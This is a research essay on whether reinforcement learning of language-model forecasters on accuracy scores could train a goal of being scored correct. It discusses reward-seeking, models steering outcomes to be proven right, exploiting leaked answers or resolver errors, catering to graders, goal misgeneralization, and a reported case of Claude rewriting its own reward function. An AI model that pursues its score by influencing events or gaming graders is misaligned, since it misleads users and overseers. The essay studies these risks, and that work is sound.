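# Whether rewarding forecast accuracy trains a learned goal of being scored correct

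## The question, and how a forecasting model is scored

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting a probability on an event, such as an election result or a central bank's rate cut. Human forecasters do it in tournaments and on prediction markets. In the past few years, researchers have also taught it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and many of them use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a grader (here usually a short formula) scores the answer, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because waiting months for each score would be slow, developers train mostly on resolved questions, whose outcomes are already known, and withhold any source dated after the simulated forecast date. Once in use, the model faces open questions, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

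People disagree about whether a model trained this way could come to care how events turn out. Those who think the method is safe argue that a model answering a question about last year's election cannot change who won, so none of its reward can come from changing the result. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a 2026 post by a developer who has trained such models, calls the approach "a lot safer" than building ever more agentic systems because the reward concerns only what will happen. The post still recommends keeping the forecaster cut off from the network. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that the design of Scientist AI, a proposed predictor whose training ignores the downstream effects of its predictions, removes the incentive to manipulate people.

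Their critics can accept all of this and still worry, because a model's training reward does not settle which goal it learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, documented models that competently pursued the wrong goal in new situations although every reward in training had been correct. A forecaster might likewise learn the goal of being scored correct. That goal would be harmless on a resolved question, but on an open one it would give the model a stake in the outcome, since one result would serve the goal better than the other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that an attempt to manipulate future data earns no reward in a run that trains on a fixed dataset. It also addresses the objection that an optimizer might emerge inside the model and generalize in ways the training objective never rewarded.

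No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether rewarding a forecaster for accuracy trains a goal of being scored correct, so the evidence must come from related cases. Some projects train on questions that have not yet resolved. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which agents forecast real events before they happen and receive their reward afterwards.

### Scores that make honesty pay

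The Brier loss is (r − y)², where r is the probability the model reports and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% has a loss of 0.25 on every question. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so developers put a minus sign in front of the loss. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *FutureWorld* both use −(r − y)² as the reward. *FutureWorld* gives −1, the lowest possible reward, to an answer that contains no valid probability.

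Suppose now that the event has a chance p of happening and that the report does nothing to change p. The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when r equals p. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty and does not depend on r.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. The honest forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Overclaiming with a forecast of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which raises the expected loss to 0.33. Hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. If the question has already resolved, the outcome is fixed, so the 60% describes the evidence. It means that of many questions that looked like this one on the forecast date, six in ten resolved yes.

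Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define a strictly proper scoring rule in *AlphaBet*, a system that trains a model to search for evidence and then forecast. Let S(q, Y) be the score that a reported distribution q earns when the outcome is Y. The rule is strictly proper if, whenever outcomes follow q, reporting q earns a higher expected score than any other report. This comparison holds the distribution of outcomes fixed, so it assumes that changing the report doesn't change the outcomes. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* studies one such case, in which a decision-maker acts on the forecasts and an accuracy-maximizing agent gains by steering that person towards more predictable actions.

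The log score is the other common choice. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Setting the derivative p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) to zero gives r = p again, and in the 60% case the honest report has an expected score of about −0.67. Unlike the Brier loss, the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who declares an event impossible and sees it happen. Programmers usually prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but Ye and colleagues point out that the score is then no longer exactly proper.

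Some sensible-looking rewards are not proper. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for a correct yes or no and 0 otherwise, as in much training on mathematics and code. On the 60% question, a model that answers yes with probability a has an expected reward of 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest when a = 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained on such a reward will be overconfident.

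### How the score changes the model

A language model samples its text, so it can answer the same question many times with different reasoning and different probabilities. Most of the forecasting projects train on this variation with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a hard problem on which the model fails 31 of 32 attempts. GRPO strongly reinforces the reasoning in the successful attempt, making the model more likely to reason that way again, and makes the reasoning in the failed attempts less likely. An episode consists of all the actions that share one reward (search queries, intermediate reasoning and the final number), and the reward affects them all together.

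Rewards for forecasts vary by degree. If the model samples four reports on the 60% question, the algorithm compares each report's reward with the group's average. The difference, called the report's advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that report.

| Report | Brier loss if yes | Advantage if yes | Brier loss if no | Advantage if no | Average advantage at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
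| 0.3 | 0.49 | −0.2625 | 0.09 | +0.2875 | −0.0425 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.0225 | 0.25 | +0.1275 | +0.0375 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | +0.0675 | 0.36 | +0.0175 | +0.0475 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.2175 | 0.81 | −0.4325 | −0.0425 |

On any single question, an honest report of 0.6 scores worse than a bolder one. If the answer was yes, the update favours 0.9, and if it was no, the update favours 0.3. The honest report scores better only over many comparable questions. Levy makes the same point with a die. Even when a model correctly gives a six one chance in six, training will sometimes favour a prediction of certainty. To test how much this noise matters, he took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and graded a small model against a simulated yes or no drawn with that chance. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as with the true answers.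 In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Two runs of a small model are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) add that rewarding a single realized outcome can also teach a model to rationalize outcomes in its reasoning.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that this division changes the forecast a model is trained toward, because the spread of rewards depends on which outcome occurred. In the limit of large groups, the effect is the same as dividing the true chance of each outcome by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescaling so that the chances add up to one. In the table, the spread is about 0.17 if the event happens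 and 0.27 if it does not, which moves the target from 0.60 to roughly 0.70. A developer could therefore use a proper score and still train a model to exaggerate. Ye and colleagues leave the division out, as does *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*.

The example matters beyond its technical fix because it shows that the changes training makes to a model may not match the reward formula. This mismatch can be numerical, even before considering the model's goals.

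### Three goals that earn the same reward

If the developer gets the scoring arithmetic right and the finished model reports 0.6 for events that have a 60% chance of happening, at least three different learned goals could produce that behaviour. "Goal" here means what the model's behaviour in new situations is organized to bring about. Shah and colleagues use a similar behavioural test, which doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire it.

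The model may be a plain forecaster, which turns evidence into a probability and reports it. Scores in training shaped how such a forecaster does this, much as marked homework shapes how a person does arithmetic, but it doesn't choose its forecasts, or anything else, to get a better score.

The model may instead be a score-seeker that aims only for a high score in the current episode. It gives whatever answer it expects the current grader to reward. In training, that answer is its honest probability, because the grader applies the Brier formula to a known outcome. If the grader were instead a human reader who likes confident prose, the model would write confident prose. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a fictional case involving roughly this kind of model.

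A third possibility is that the model may be a score-seeker whose goal is to be found correct when the question resolves, however long that takes. In training, the resolution is already known, so this goal and the previous one favor the same answer. The two goals diverge when the question is still open. If this third model reports a probability of 0.6, its loss will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, which gives it a stake of 0.20 in the event happening. A plain forecaster would receive the same losses, but it has no such stake because reducing them is not its goal.

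Training on resolved questions can't distinguish these goals by their scores. A model can change its research and its report but not the outcome, and an honest report gets the best expected score whatever the model's goal. All three goals therefore earn an expected loss of 0.24 in the 60% case, and the update strengthens whichever one produced the answer. A limit on answer length might slightly favor the plain forecaster, which doesn't write about its grader, but nobody has measured such an effect. Real models could also mix the three, pursuing one goal on some kinds of question and another on others.

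### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

If we cannot tell the candidates apart by their scores, we have to ask which of them training tends to produce. The best-known argument against expecting a score-seeker comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, whose *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects to describing reinforcement learning as if the trained system must seek reward. Turner argues that reward is the signal the algorithm uses to determine which computations to strengthen. It "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", which may or may not concern reward.

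In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The computations active just before each reward are about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the reinforcement. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, and Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. A robot that by then works towards tidy rooms would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would retrain it to stop tidying.

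Turner argues that selecting for systems that get high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few humans make fitness their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it: if the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training favours "reach the red object" just as strongly as "get reward". Applied to forecasting, this argument favours the plain forecaster, because a model can earn a good Brier score by searching for base rates, comparing sources and adjusting for the time remaining, without considering its score.

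Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that when a system understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, will therefore select the reward-seeking policy over time. He also thought the analogy to humans was weak, because much besides reward learning shapes human motives.

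In 2022, Turner argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward appeared early in training, when the system would not yet know what reward was. But language models learn what reward is from the text they read before reinforcement learning begins. In his follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws that argument and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

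That number is weak evidence about forecasters, because either kind of score-seeker only has to choose its answers for the sake of the score and need not tamper with anything. Turner reports no experimental data on this behaviour and notes that different motives can produce identical actions. One reader of the follow-up took the evidence to count against pure reward optimizers but in favour of a weaker possibility, that a model is at least partly driven to do whatever passes for solving the task. For a forecaster, that means being scored correct.

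Christiano's argument applies less to forecasting than to most other training. Pursuing reward outperforms pursuing the task only where the two diverge. They diverge often when a human rater can be flattered or a software test has gaps, and Christiano called perfect agreement between them "an extremely strong condition". A proper score on a settled outcome comes unusually close to meeting that condition. The two still diverge in cases such as a question that the resolver settled wrongly, or by an odd reading of its terms, where a model that predicts the ruling scores better than one that predicts the event. Outside such cases, a score-seeking model does no better or worse than a plain forecaster, so training would do nothing to remove a score-seeking habit that the model acquired in earlier training.

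## Forecasters trained on resolved questions: what the reward can and cannot pay for

Christiano's condition, that pursuing reward should never bring more reward than pursuing the task, depends on more than the scoring formula. Developers also write the questions, decide what the model may read and settle the answers, and a mistake in any of these steps can lead the score to reward something other than forecasting. Several teams have described their training runs in enough detail to show where this happens. Nearly all the results are self-reported, some by companies that build forecasting systems, and they measure accuracy, not learned goals.

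### The training runs

The simplest design uses no numerical reward. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two models each write a pair of forecasts for each of about 9,400 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on events. They trained each model to prefer the forecast that was closer to the outcome. As a control, they trained copies on randomly assigned preferences. For one model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, the control copy forecast no better than the untrained original, but the copy trained on outcomes did. That model's improvement therefore came from the outcomes and not from the extra news in the prompts.

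A ranking shows which forecast was closer but not by how much. On the 60% question, a forecast of 0.9 beats a forecast of 0.6 six times out of ten, so ranking favours an overconfident forecast that the Brier loss would penalise. The DeepSeek model became bolder after training. The share of its forecasts with a loss below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share with a loss above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Better forecasting could explain the increase in small losses but not the increase in large ones.

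The next run used the Brier loss itself. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 written by software. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model headlines from before that date. When seven of its forecasts were combined, the model beat OpenAI's o1, a far larger reasoning model, but not the market price. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

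In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) switched to the log score and trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that an automated pipeline generated from news reports. The trained model outperformed a model from the same family seven times its size on questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) mostly used open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date, partly because yes-or-no questions reward bad reasoning about half the time. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, gives an answer and the probability that it is right, and a second model checks the answer against the recorded one. They trained OpenForecaster-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and report that it competes with much larger models.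 Its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, also improved on science and general-knowledge tests that involve no forecasting.

Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions with a Brier reward. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where a constant answer of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly above the best general models in the comparison.

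In all these runs the model read material that someone else had already gathered. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search during the episode, so the reward shaped its research as well as its final forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with up to ten turns and three web searches for each, and report that it finished ahead of every frontier model they tested. However, its margin over Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.002 on 265 questions, and both models have a higher loss than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The test was hard because it used questions on which traders were undecided and hid the market price. The improvement in calibration is a firmer result, with the average gap between confidence and frequency falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

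The losses below come from different sets of questions, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Model | Training questions | Reward | Brier loss untrained | Brier loss trained | Others on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | about 9,400 | closer forecast preferred | 0.212 | 0.197 | GPT-4o 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | negative Brier loss | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1 0.202; market price 0.151 |
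| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | log score | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B 0.211 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | 1 minus Brier loss | – | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5 0.256; always 50% 0.250 |

The developer whose 2026 post called forecasting "a lot safer" than agentic training also let a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, search for information during training episodes. The search tools imitate a live internet but exclude anything from after the forecast date. Searches cover old Wikipedia revisions and a news service, and web pages come from the Wayback Machine, which archives past versions of sites. The developer reports that, after training that cost a few thousand dollars, the model clearly beat large commercial models on 100 resolved questions from a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament.

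Leaked answers can't affect the results of live contests, but the evidence from these contests is limited. One of the DeepSeek checkpoints entered Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. In another contest, in autumn 2025, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained with reinforcement learning beat a simpler baseline on numeric questions, 14.59 to 9.25, but lost to it on yes-or-no questions, −0.7 to 2.4. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* notes that the sample was small.

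### Why changing the outcome earns nothing

Afifi and colleagues write down the objective that their training maximizes. With r_τ for the probability that the model reports at the end of an episode τ, it is

J(θ) = E_(q,y)∼D E_τ∼π_θ [1 − (r_τ − y)²]

E means an average. D is the fixed collection of questions q with their recorded outcomes y, θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and π_θ is the model's distribution over episodes on a given question. Training changes θ, which appears only in the inner average. The gradient, the direction in which training moves θ, is therefore

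∇J = E_(q,y)∼D E_τ∼π_θ [(1 − (r_τ − y)²) ∇ log π_θ(τ | q)]

The last factor is the change in θ that would make the episode more likely, and the reward determines its weight. The outcome y enters as a stored number, and the expression has no term for how y would have differed if the model had reported something else.

The missing term is easy to write out. Suppose the report could move the event, and let f(r) be the chance of a yes when the model reports r. The expected loss is f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r², and its slope in r is

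2(r − f(r)) + f′(r)(1 − 2r)

The first part draws the report towards the true chance, and the second rewards influence over the outcome. If higher reports make the event more likely, f′(r) is positive. For any report above one half, the second part is then negative, which favours raising the report further to reduce the loss. When the outcome is already recorded, f is the same for every r, so f′ is zero and only the reward for honesty remains.

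Comparing episodes within a group does not change this. Afifi and colleagues sample eight episodes for each question and grade all eight against the same y, so no episode can score higher than the others by altering the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also keep the model away from the outcome by generating every question and answer before training starts and by settling the answers with a separate model that never sees a forecast. They say they are exploring feedback loops in deployed systems but did not evaluate them. Training on questions scored after deployment could make f′ nonzero again.

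Training on resolved questions penalizes a model for acting on influence it doesn't have. Suppose a model falsely believes that reporting 0.9 on the 60% question would raise the event's chance to 90%. Under that belief, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, compared with 0.24 for an honest report of 0.6. But the report has no effect, so the event still happens 60% of the time and the average loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Over many such questions, training therefore makes the model less likely to report 0.9.

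A score-seeker with accurate beliefs avoids this penalty. It would push the event's probability towards 90% if it could, but it correctly believes it can't, so it reports an honest 60%. In effect, it influences the outcome when it can and otherwise forecasts honestly. Only the honest behaviour occurs in training, so the reward can't directly weaken the tendency to influence outcomes, although changes to parameters that both behaviours share might strengthen or weaken it by accident.

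### Whether the model knows that the question is settled

On the argument so far, the score-seeker has accurate beliefs about its influence, and those beliefs depend partly on whether it can tell a resolved question from an open one. If it can, its honesty in training is no evidence of how it would treat an open question. It would have behaved well because the outcomes were already fixed, and that reason would no longer apply once the model was in use.

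If the model can't tell whether a question has already resolved, training tests more. A model that has the goal of being scored correct and treats every question as open will sometimes conclude that its answer could affect the event. When it acts on that conclusion, it loses reward, like the model that reported 0.9. This would count in the method's favour, but only to a limited extent. The model might keep its goal and learn only that its reports don't affect events. It also has no chance to try other kinds of influence. An environment that offers only search and calculation gives the model no email account with which to lobby a minister, so training never penalizes lobbying.

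The evidence is mixed on whether models recognize that a question has already been resolved. The developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 saw no sign that the model realized it was in the past, but describes no test for this. Chandak and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models they started from gave inconsistent knowledge cutoffs, most often October 2023 or June 2024, and usually treated questions about 2024 as being about the future. Such models might mistake a resolved question for an open one simply because they place the present too early.

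Messages from the environment can also give a model reason to suspect that the forecast date is not today's date. Afifi and colleagues print two full episodes on whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a forecast date of 11 June. Their trained model wrote that it should avoid "outcome words" in its searches so as not to retrieve later information. Claude Opus 4.5 received an error message that the filter had rejected a page for containing 18 June, a date after the cutoff, and concluded that the page held later information. Neither remark proves that either model thought the question was settled. A page from early June can mention a meeting planned for the 18th, and 18 June was still before the deadline.

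A model that is told the answer to a question may repeat it instead of estimating a probability. In an example from Levy, a model had to forecast whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. In October, another model wrote in a summary that the question had already resolved and that the answer must be yes. The forecasting model then reported 100%. The summary had misstated what happened, and the market stood at 0.6% at the time. Either a plain forecaster or a score-seeker would have repeated the supposed answer.

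How much recognition matters depends on the question. A language model has no influence over a French election, whether it was last year or is next month, and a score-seeker that understands this reports honestly in both cases. Hiding the date tests a score-seeker only on questions where it thinks its answer could affect the outcome. The DeepSeek training set included some questions like this, in which people asked whether they would regret a personal decision. In use, a forecast on such a question may well change what the person does.

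### What else the score pays for

The derivation rules out reward for changing the outcome, but not for influencing anything else an episode can affect, including which documents the model finds and whether a grader accepts its wording. A score-seeking model can use these to score higher than one that only forecasts, so training could actively favour score-seeking.

The most obvious case is finding out the answer. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) warns that when an agent trains on past events, its tools may return documents written after the event that give away the result. The incentive is large. Suppose that seven of eight episodes on the 60% question end in an honest forecast of 0.6 and the eighth finds a report of the result. The eighth has a loss of zero and the group's average expected loss is 0.21, so the successful search gets an advantage of 0.21. In the earlier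 example with four reports, an honest forecast had an average advantage of less than 0.05. A few leaks could therefore shape the model's search habits more than many careful forecasts.

Chandak and colleagues came closest to observing this. They had told the model that wrote their questions not to reveal the answers, yet over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. When they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting. After they removed the leaks, the same procedure improved it. They suspect that the first model learned shortcuts, which would fit these results, but they don't show which ones. The formula could have scored every forecast in that run correctly, and every outcome was fixed, yet what the model learned didn't carry over to clean questions. A habit of looking for the answer in the question would be enough to explain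 this, without a goal of scoring well.

Answers can also leak through the model's memory. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel and colleagues show the model each question only once, because on a second pass it "learns the future", in effect recalling results it has already seen.

They present their other two precautions as additions for testing. They used OpenAI's o3 to find questions whose headlines contained later information, and excluded those questions from the test set. They also restricted the test set to questions due to close before they assembled the data. Without this restriction, a collection of resolved questions contains too many that ended in yes, because a question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early only if it happens. Both steps make the reported accuracy more trustworthy, but during training the model may still have earned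 reward from later information in the headlines or from leaning towards yes.

Afifi and colleagues also filter during training, which matters more for what the model learns. Their environment blocks prediction-market sites, drops results and lines of text that carry dates after the cutoff, and passes what remains to Claude Haiku, a smaller model that checks for undated pages and indirect clues to the answer. Haiku made no mistakes on their labelled test cases. The other four models they tried erred only by discarding too much.

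Such filters rely on dates that can be wrong. In *Forecast-Dojo*, an environment that replays past events for forecasting agents, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) take an article's date from its metadata or, failing that, use the date when a crawler collected it. They warn that dating an article too early would reveal future events to the agent. Chandak and colleagues leave a wider margin by giving the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. This can still fail because newspapers report some events late, and Chandak and colleagues did not correct the problem in the training questions because of the cost.

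None of these teams reports a model that deliberately searched for leaks. The trained model that avoided "outcome words" seems to have learned to avoid them, but a model seeking a high score would also avoid those words, because it had only three searches and would waste one if the filter removed every result. Another result, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as discipline, is similarly ambiguous. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per episode, largely because the model stopped repeating searches after empty or filtered results. That might be good judgement, or the model might have adjusted to an environment where the filter makes many searches fail. On the live internet, where those searches would succeed, the same habit could reduce accuracy.

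### Copied prices, odd rulings and missing answers

A market price is available before the outcome, so using it doesn't leak the answer. It is also usually a better forecast than the model could produce. When the models tested by Afifi and colleagues could see the price, they all scored close to the crowd, with losses between 0.186 and 0.215 against the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Afifi and colleagues hid the price because otherwise they would have been measuring copying. Copying is sensible for a user who wants a good forecast, but it doesn't teach a model to forecast questions that have no market.

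Levy instead trained models to match the market price. His earlier attempt to train on real outcomes had produced models that answered 50% to every question, which he attributed to noise. He now thinks that dividing by the standard deviation, the step that distorts a proper score, also weakened those experiments. Rewarding closeness to the Polymarket price worked better, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This method directly rewards a model for finding the price, but in a note of October 2026, Levy counted only eight summaries out of 1,024 that contained the current price or something close to it, too few to explain his result. The DeepSeek developer also tried training on prices and found that the gains carried over poorly to other questions. The developer guesses that heavily traded questions attract a lot of online commentary,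 so the model learned to look for somebody else's forecast.

Someone also has to decide how each question resolved. In the first of these projects, Turtel and colleagues excluded questions with ambiguous resolutions. *Future-as-Label* used a frozen copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resolve questions, and discarded those Gemini could not resolve with confidence. Turtel and colleagues argue that Gemini's errors add noise but create no reward that depends on the forecasting model. That model indeed cannot persuade Gemini, which never reads its forecasts. But it could learn to predict a consistent error, such as counting announced mergers as completed. They acknowledge that automated resolution may be biased, and report no sign that the model exploited this.

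Some gaps come from the reward's design. Chandak and colleagues first trained OpenForecaster with a version of the Brier score in which an answer given with probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if correct and −q² if wrong. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, honestly reporting q = p scores p² on average. A guess with a 5% chance therefore scores 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence, which the trained model did in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer raised the average score for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Both rewards favour an honest probability, but the first gave the model little reason to offer a guess that was unlikely to be right.

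In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel and colleagues had a different problem. Training sometimes led the model to produce gibberish or mix Chinese and English. They deducted reward for such text and for missing explanations, and allowed a bonus for the quality of an explanation. The deductions are easy to defend, but the bonus rewards prose that a scorer rates highly even if the forecast is no better. This is a small example of a plain forecaster and a model that caters to its grader receiving different rewards.

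### From a simple reward to an aligned answer

In the post, the DeepSeek developer expects the final output to be aligned because training has consistently rewarded one simple and objective thing: saying what will happen.

Much of this argument is sound. If filters keep out leaked answers and copied prices, training does little to favour a model that seeks a high score over one that simply forecasts, so developers worried about learned goals have good reason to prefer this reward to most others.

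But "simple" and "objective" describe the grader. Concluding that the model's output is aligned requires assuming that a model rewarded for saying what will happen comes to aim at doing so. A model that aims to be scored correct would have received the same rewards. The assumption may well be true, and Turner's account of reward as a signal gives some reason to believe it. But neither the accuracy results nor success in live contests tests it, because a model with either aim would try to forecast well.

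The starting model matters too, because a clean forecasting reward would not remove a score-seeking habit learned in earlier training. Chandak and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which they chose for one experiment because it had no earlier reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points. Comparing such a model with one that had learned to exploit faulty tests would show whether the habit persists, but they compared only forecasting performance.

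The post also describes a hope of extending the method from events to advice, by having the model predict what advice a user would be happy to have followed. If developers collected that reward by giving people the model's advice and seeing how they felt, the outcome would depend on the model's answer, so f′ would no longer be zero, even though the reward might be just as simple.

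## CoinRun and later experiments: correct rewards that taught the wrong goal

Since at least 2016, alignment researchers have discussed the possibility that a system could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The first experiments to demonstrate this used agents far simpler than a language model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to play video games and then changed one feature of each game. The networks still played skilfully, but they no longer pursued what had earned them the reward.

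### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall.

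They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right had always led to the coin, so an agent with the goal of going right would have received the same reward as one with the goal of reaching the coin.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin had some influence on it, but not enough for it to collect the coin reliably.

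Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, an agent that always reached the end but missed every randomly placed coin would have averaged a reward of 9.8 instead of 10, and this small loss was apparently enough to change what the agent learned. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but the agent had learned from that variety only how to get through a level.

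Results from a second game suggest that a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Widening the region helped, but the agents kept relying on location until it was quite large. One possible reason for the difference from CoinRun is that a displaced coin could be anywhere in the level, whereas agents were still rewarded for heading toward the corner when the cheese was near it.

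The CoinRun agent might have learned to reach the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept running in all 114 trials where it got that far. The network also contained a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps guide training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's behaviour therefore didn't follow its own estimate of future reward, which fits Turner's argument that reward can shape a system's habits without becoming its goal.

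Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute may depend on simpler features, or it may come up more often and so give the agent more guidance. In one of their games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

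It is often hard to predict which goal a network will learn more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone looking at the training levels would have had little reason to expect colour to matter more than shape.

### A wrong guide and a redundant question

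Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent they had not designed to fail. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, a second player always visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a player that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this player too, losing reward with each mistake, and earned less than it would have by moving at random.

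The agent could see these losses, because its past reward was part of its input. If its goal had been to increase that reward, it should have stopped following the other player and tried a different order. Both this agent and the CoinRun agent were trained with a correct reward, but each learned to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, not the reward itself.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in a language model, Gopher. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values and then giving the answer. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2 it first asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted both the intended rule of asking only for unknown values and a rule of always asking at least one question.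 The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and reading examples doesn't change a model's parameters, so it shows only that a language model can also settle on an unintended rule when its examples fit more than one.

In two other experiments, the agent's own success created the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

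The second agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward collapsed and stayed low for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing.

A forecaster could change its own situation in a similar way. Few people act on poor forecasts, so a weak model has little influence on events. If training makes the model good enough for investors or governments to rely on, its forecasts may start to affect outcomes. The model would then be answering questions whose outcomes depend partly on its forecasts, and its training would have included none of these.

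### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

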